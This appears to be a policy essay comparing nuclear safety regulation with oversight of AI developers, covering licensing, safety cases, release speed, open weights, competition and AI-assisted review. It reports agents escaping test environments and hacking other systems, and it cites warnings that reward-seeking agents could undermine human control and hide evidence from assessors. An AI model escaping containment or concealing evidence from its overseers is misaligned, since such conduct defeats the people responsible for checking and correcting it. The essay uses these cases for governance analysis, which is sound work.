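Nuclear operators also learn by doing. They start a new reactor at very low power and raise the power in steps, comparing the measurements with their predictions. They decide beforehand which results would make them stop. An AI developer could release models gradually with the same checks, so the useful disagreement is about how much the developer must know before each step.

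### No licensing regulator stands behind the committee

An AI developer that copied the advisory nuclear safety committee without a regulator like the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would get the weakest part of the arrangement. The best counterargument is that governments have started to introduce outside oversight, and that a developer can give its committee a veto in the meantime.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that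 the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

However, some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing, as The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can act against a dangerous product but not a dangerous experiment, whereas ONR can stop both.

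US policy has been less predictable. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order laid the basis for a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, was more worried that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

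Events soon gave Heath's concern some support. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the episode as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable regulatory system. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

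By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could share a model with other governments. A UK nuclear licensee can read its 36 licence conditions and the guides that ONR's inspectors use, whereas an American AI developer knows that officials may stop a release but has much less idea what safety case would satisfy them. No published rule lets those officials see the advice of a company's internal reviewers.

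In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed oversight closer to ONR's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law requiring the leading developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

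David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His worry is reasonable, since a large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already raised a related concern about Amodei's earlier proposals. He asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

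Both objections support keeping AI companies from writing the rules more than they support having no regulator. Nuclear operators pay most of ONR's costs, but they do not decide what their licences require. A law that applied only to the most capable models would also exempt most small companies. However, the proposals have not yet been adopted, and the pledge on safety controls that AI executives signed at a meeting with Trump around the start of October is not binding.

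AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, so the case for a purely advisory committee fails for them. The rest of the nuclear model depends much less on a regulator, because a company can voluntarily grade its experiments, answer letters of concern and appoint assessors who did not write the safety case.

### There is no settled engineering basis for an AI safety case

An engineer assessing a cooling pump can look up how often similar pumps have failed and knows the physics of moving water. Nobody can work out in the same way what a new AI model will do in every situation. Robinson called the industry's measures of how well models match human values "coarse". OpenAI says AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as nuclear ones because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

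Researchers have nevertheless argued for borrowing safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) pointed to their use in nuclear power and aviation. They thought safety cases could help both companies and governments, because developers increasingly need to explain why their systems are safe enough.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York think that work on AI safety cases has adopted the name without much of the method. They compare AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers consider an engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and tests, such as firing birds at it, are only part of the evidence. People who write AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers could not find anything badly wrong.

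They also criticise a published example in which the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If a model failed all 50 hacking tasks in a test, the developer would still have to explain why this means it can't help a criminal. An assessor can challenge those reasons only if they are written down.

The York researchers' conclusion makes it harder to cite the nuclear record in support of safety cases for AI. If AI developers leave out the techniques that made safety cases useful in other industries, the success of safety cases in those industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI. The researchers do think the techniques can transfer. For instance, a developer could start the safety case before training and consider at that stage whether to use a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning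 harder to read.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism the paper discusses, thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. A team whose job is to argue that a model is safe will naturally notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. An independent assessor would partly remedy this, as would requiring the team to list the strongest evidence against its conclusion.

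The best reply to this difficulty is that nuclear safety cases began when operators had far less experience than they do now. The UK formally introduced them in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Nuclear engineers made up for some of what they didn't know with wide margins and strong containment. AI developers can do something similar by isolating a model and limiting its tools.

A signed AI safety case therefore can't give nearly as much confidence as a good nuclear one, and a committee should not treat the two as equivalent. But weak evidence is a reason for more independent assessment. The assessor must be allowed to write that nobody knows whether a claim is true, and the developer should decide in advance to limit or cancel the release if that happens.

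### Releases come within weeks or months

ONR typically asks for about three months after a licensee's own review, which is a long time at OpenAI's pace. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. A three-month review of the first model would have ended after the second came out. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August OpenAI had also begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

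Nuclear operators also work under time pressure, because every day of an outage costs them money. To save time, they do most of the assessment before the outage begins. An AI developer could likewise have assessors examine its monitors, computer security and list of threats separately from any one release. For each new model, the assessors could then concentrate on what had changed. If the parts common to all releases took six weeks of a nine-week assessment, the release itself would need three.

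AI developers also partly choose their own schedules. OpenAI has shown that it can stop training for two weeks and cancel a launch without a breakthrough in safety research. So far, fast releases have changed when assessors do their work but have not made it impossible.

That could stop being true if AI takes over AI research. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate the research within 18 months, though his own estimate ranges from several months to several years. He thinks the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. A three-month review would then take up half of that period, and a part-time committee could not keep up just by reading faster.

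The only workable design would pause the research at hold points. Amodei's suggested 60 to 90 days is close to ONR's three months. If developers or governments would not accept such pauses, the nuclear model would not work for fully automated research, because reviewers would always be assessing a model that the company had already replaced.

### A model can be copied and has no site boundary

A nuclear site licence covers a defined piece of land, and the reactor stays there. An AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can copy them. The same model may answer millions of people at once, so a single flaw can appear everywhere on the same day. During the July tests, OpenAI's agents caused trouble elsewhere without the model being copied, because they could reach other companies' computers through the internet.

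A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can still draw a useful boundary around those computers, the people who can copy files from them, and every network or tool the model can use. Adding internet access would then count as moving the boundary and would need a new assessment. The developer has one advantage over a nuclear operator: it can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown.

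Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Other people can run it without the developer's monitors and train it to ignore its safeguards. The developer's internal regulator has no site to inspect, and a periodic review might find a serious danger that the company can no longer remove.

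If a system's weights are published, the nuclear model can't be used to oversee it throughout its life. Only the assessment before release still applies, and it has to be stricter because there will be no later hold point. The safety case must also cover modified versions of the system. OpenAI similarly thinks a developer considering publication should examine a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could alter the system.

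Theft of a model's weights creates the same problem without anyone having approved a release. A developer should therefore grade the security of its weights as carefully as it grades a release, even if it does not plan to publish them.

### Competitors may not wait

If an AI developer's safety committee delays a model, a less careful company may release a similar one and win the developer's customers. Sizewell C does not face this risk, because no rival will build a more dangerous reactor if the plant opens a month late.

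OpenAI and Anthropic have both made versions of this argument. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but also that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says competition drives progress and prevents power from becoming concentrated. OpenAI also argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

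The argument can be correct, depending on the probabilities. Suppose a careful developer thinks its model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if released now and a 1% chance after another month of work, while a careless rival's model would have a 5% chance. Assume that only the first release matters, and let *q* be the probability that the month's delay allows the rival to release first. The total risk with the delay is (1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 5%, which reaches 2% when *q* is 25%. The careful developer should therefore wait unless it thinks the delay has more than a 25% chance of letting the rival release first.

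Even this calculation overstates the case for hurrying. If the rival is going to release its model anyway, the danger from that model exists whether or not the careful developer hurries, and the careful developer's month of work removes some of the danger from its own model. The developer also earns money from hurrying, so its managers have a reason to overestimate both *q* and the rival's carelessness.

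A safety committee can keep arguments about competition separate from the safety assessment. The assessors should judge whether the evidence supports the safety case, without considering what competitors might do. Otherwise, they may treat the belief that competitors are less careful as evidence that the developer's own model is safe. If managers believe that competition justifies accepting more risk, they should say so in writing, give their estimates and let the committee challenge them.

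There is still a case for internal review when companies compete, but competition limits what one company's review can achieve. The problem was milder for nuclear operators, because an accident at one plant damages confidence in every plant. After Chernobyl they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send teams to review each other's plants.

OpenAI's November proposal would go further by requiring developers to meet shared safety requirements before their models exceed agreed levels of capability. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't settle the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the check, and whether it slows any developer down will depend on those details. OpenAI reported that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, so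 unilateral restraint is possible, at least for a while.

### AI systems help write and check the evidence

Unlike a reactor's cooling pump, an AI model can now help write its own safety case. OpenAI has found that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's work. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes plans for an automated AI researcher that would help solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

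AI models could greatly help assessors, who are few and short of time. An assessor might trace 30 of a safety case's 300 claims back to the evidence. A model could check all 300 overnight and list the 20 that looked doubtful, leaving her the working day for the parts that needed judgement.

A model from the same family as the one under review may have the same blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in a safety case. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the flaws escape both. But if half of each reviewer's misses are flaws that neither can see because they learned from the same data, 5% of all flaws escape both, and chance overlap among the other misses brings the total to about 5.3%. The second reviewer then reduces the share of missed flaws by about half, rather than by 90%.

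Nuclear engineers call the failure of several safeguards from a single cause "common-cause failure", and often deal with it by installing a different type of equipment as a backup. An AI developer could similarly use another company's model as one of its checkers. It could also insert deliberate mistakes into some safety cases to see how many the checker finds. It should never let the model that drafted an argument assess it.

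A model that pursues the wrong aims would be a worse problem than one with blind spots. Christiano warns that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. If such a model ran the safety tests and summarised the results, an assessor who read only the summary would be relying on the model she was supposed to assess. She needs the original records and some tests that the model did not help run.

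As long as people can follow the evidence, AI assistance changes how assessors work but not why they are needed. If the evidence becomes too complicated for any person to check without trusting another AI, the comparison with independent nuclear safety assessment no longer holds, and a human signature on the final statement would mean very little. Developers should treat that situation as a reason to stop at the next hold point.

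### Two failures at Sellafield

The nuclear model has also had failures of its own. In 1999, staff at British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which then ran Sellafield, found that workers had falsified records of fuel pellets for a Japanese customer by copying old measurements instead of taking new ones. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, reported in 2000 that the fuel would have been safe to use, but criticised the management and supervision that had let this continue.

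In April 2005, BNFL discovered that about 83 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid had leaked from a broken pipe at THORP, a plant at Sellafield that reprocessed used fuel. The leak had gone unnoticed for months, and the Health and Safety Executive found that staff had missed several chances to detect it. The liquid stayed inside a sealed concrete cell, and nobody was hurt.

BNFL held a site licence the whole time. These cases show that people can stop doing checks properly despite a licence, a regulator and plenty of procedures, though they don't show how often internal checks fail. The falsified measurements were a second check on pellets that a machine had already measured, so the workers may well have thought the job pointless. An AI developer that asks bored staff to confirm thousands of automated test grades could easily get the same result. It should check some of those confirmations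 itself, and either explain why the task matters or abolish it.

The leak at THORP supports using Robinson's layers of redundancy. The people monitoring the plant missed it for months, but the concrete cell contained it without relying on them. The isolated environment around OpenAI's agents was supposed to contain them in the same way, but it failed to do so in July 2026.

### Is nuclear regulation too slow and expensive to copy?

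Critics of the comparison can also point to the cost of nuclear regulation. The government-commissioned Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, chaired by the economist John Fingleton, concluded in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It blamed overlapping regulators, excessive caution and a habit of putting process ahead of results, and called for a radical reset.

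This is a serious criticism, because unnecessary delay also harms people. A power station that opens years late may leave people relying on dirtier or more expensive energy, and a useful medical AI that spends an extra year in review can't help patients during that year. ONR and the government have accepted much of the criticism.

The Wildlife Trusts, a group of conservation charities, objected to the taskforce's proposals on environmental protection and disputed its account of the cost of protecting fish at Hinkley Point C. British regulation can't fully explain why reactors are late and expensive. Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, which use the same basic reactor design as Hinkley Point C, both opened more than a decade late under different regulators. The taskforce itself wanted to make regulation more proportionate without making plants less safe.

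The safety committee accounts for very little of the expense of nuclear safety. If ten members each spent 20 days a year on papers and meetings, the total would be 200 working days, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Redesigning a plant, producing thousands of pages of analysis and paying construction workers while they wait all cost far more. An AI developer can appoint independent committee members without adopting the nuclear industry's paperwork.

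Reviewers in either field get blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for delaying something useful, so their requests for one more test tend to accumulate. An AI developer's safety committee would still need to watch for this. It could record how long each review took, what the extra tests found and whether they changed the decision. If a test had delayed each of the last ten releases by two weeks and never affected the result, the committee should have to justify keeping it, perhaps by arguing that it guards against a rare disaster.
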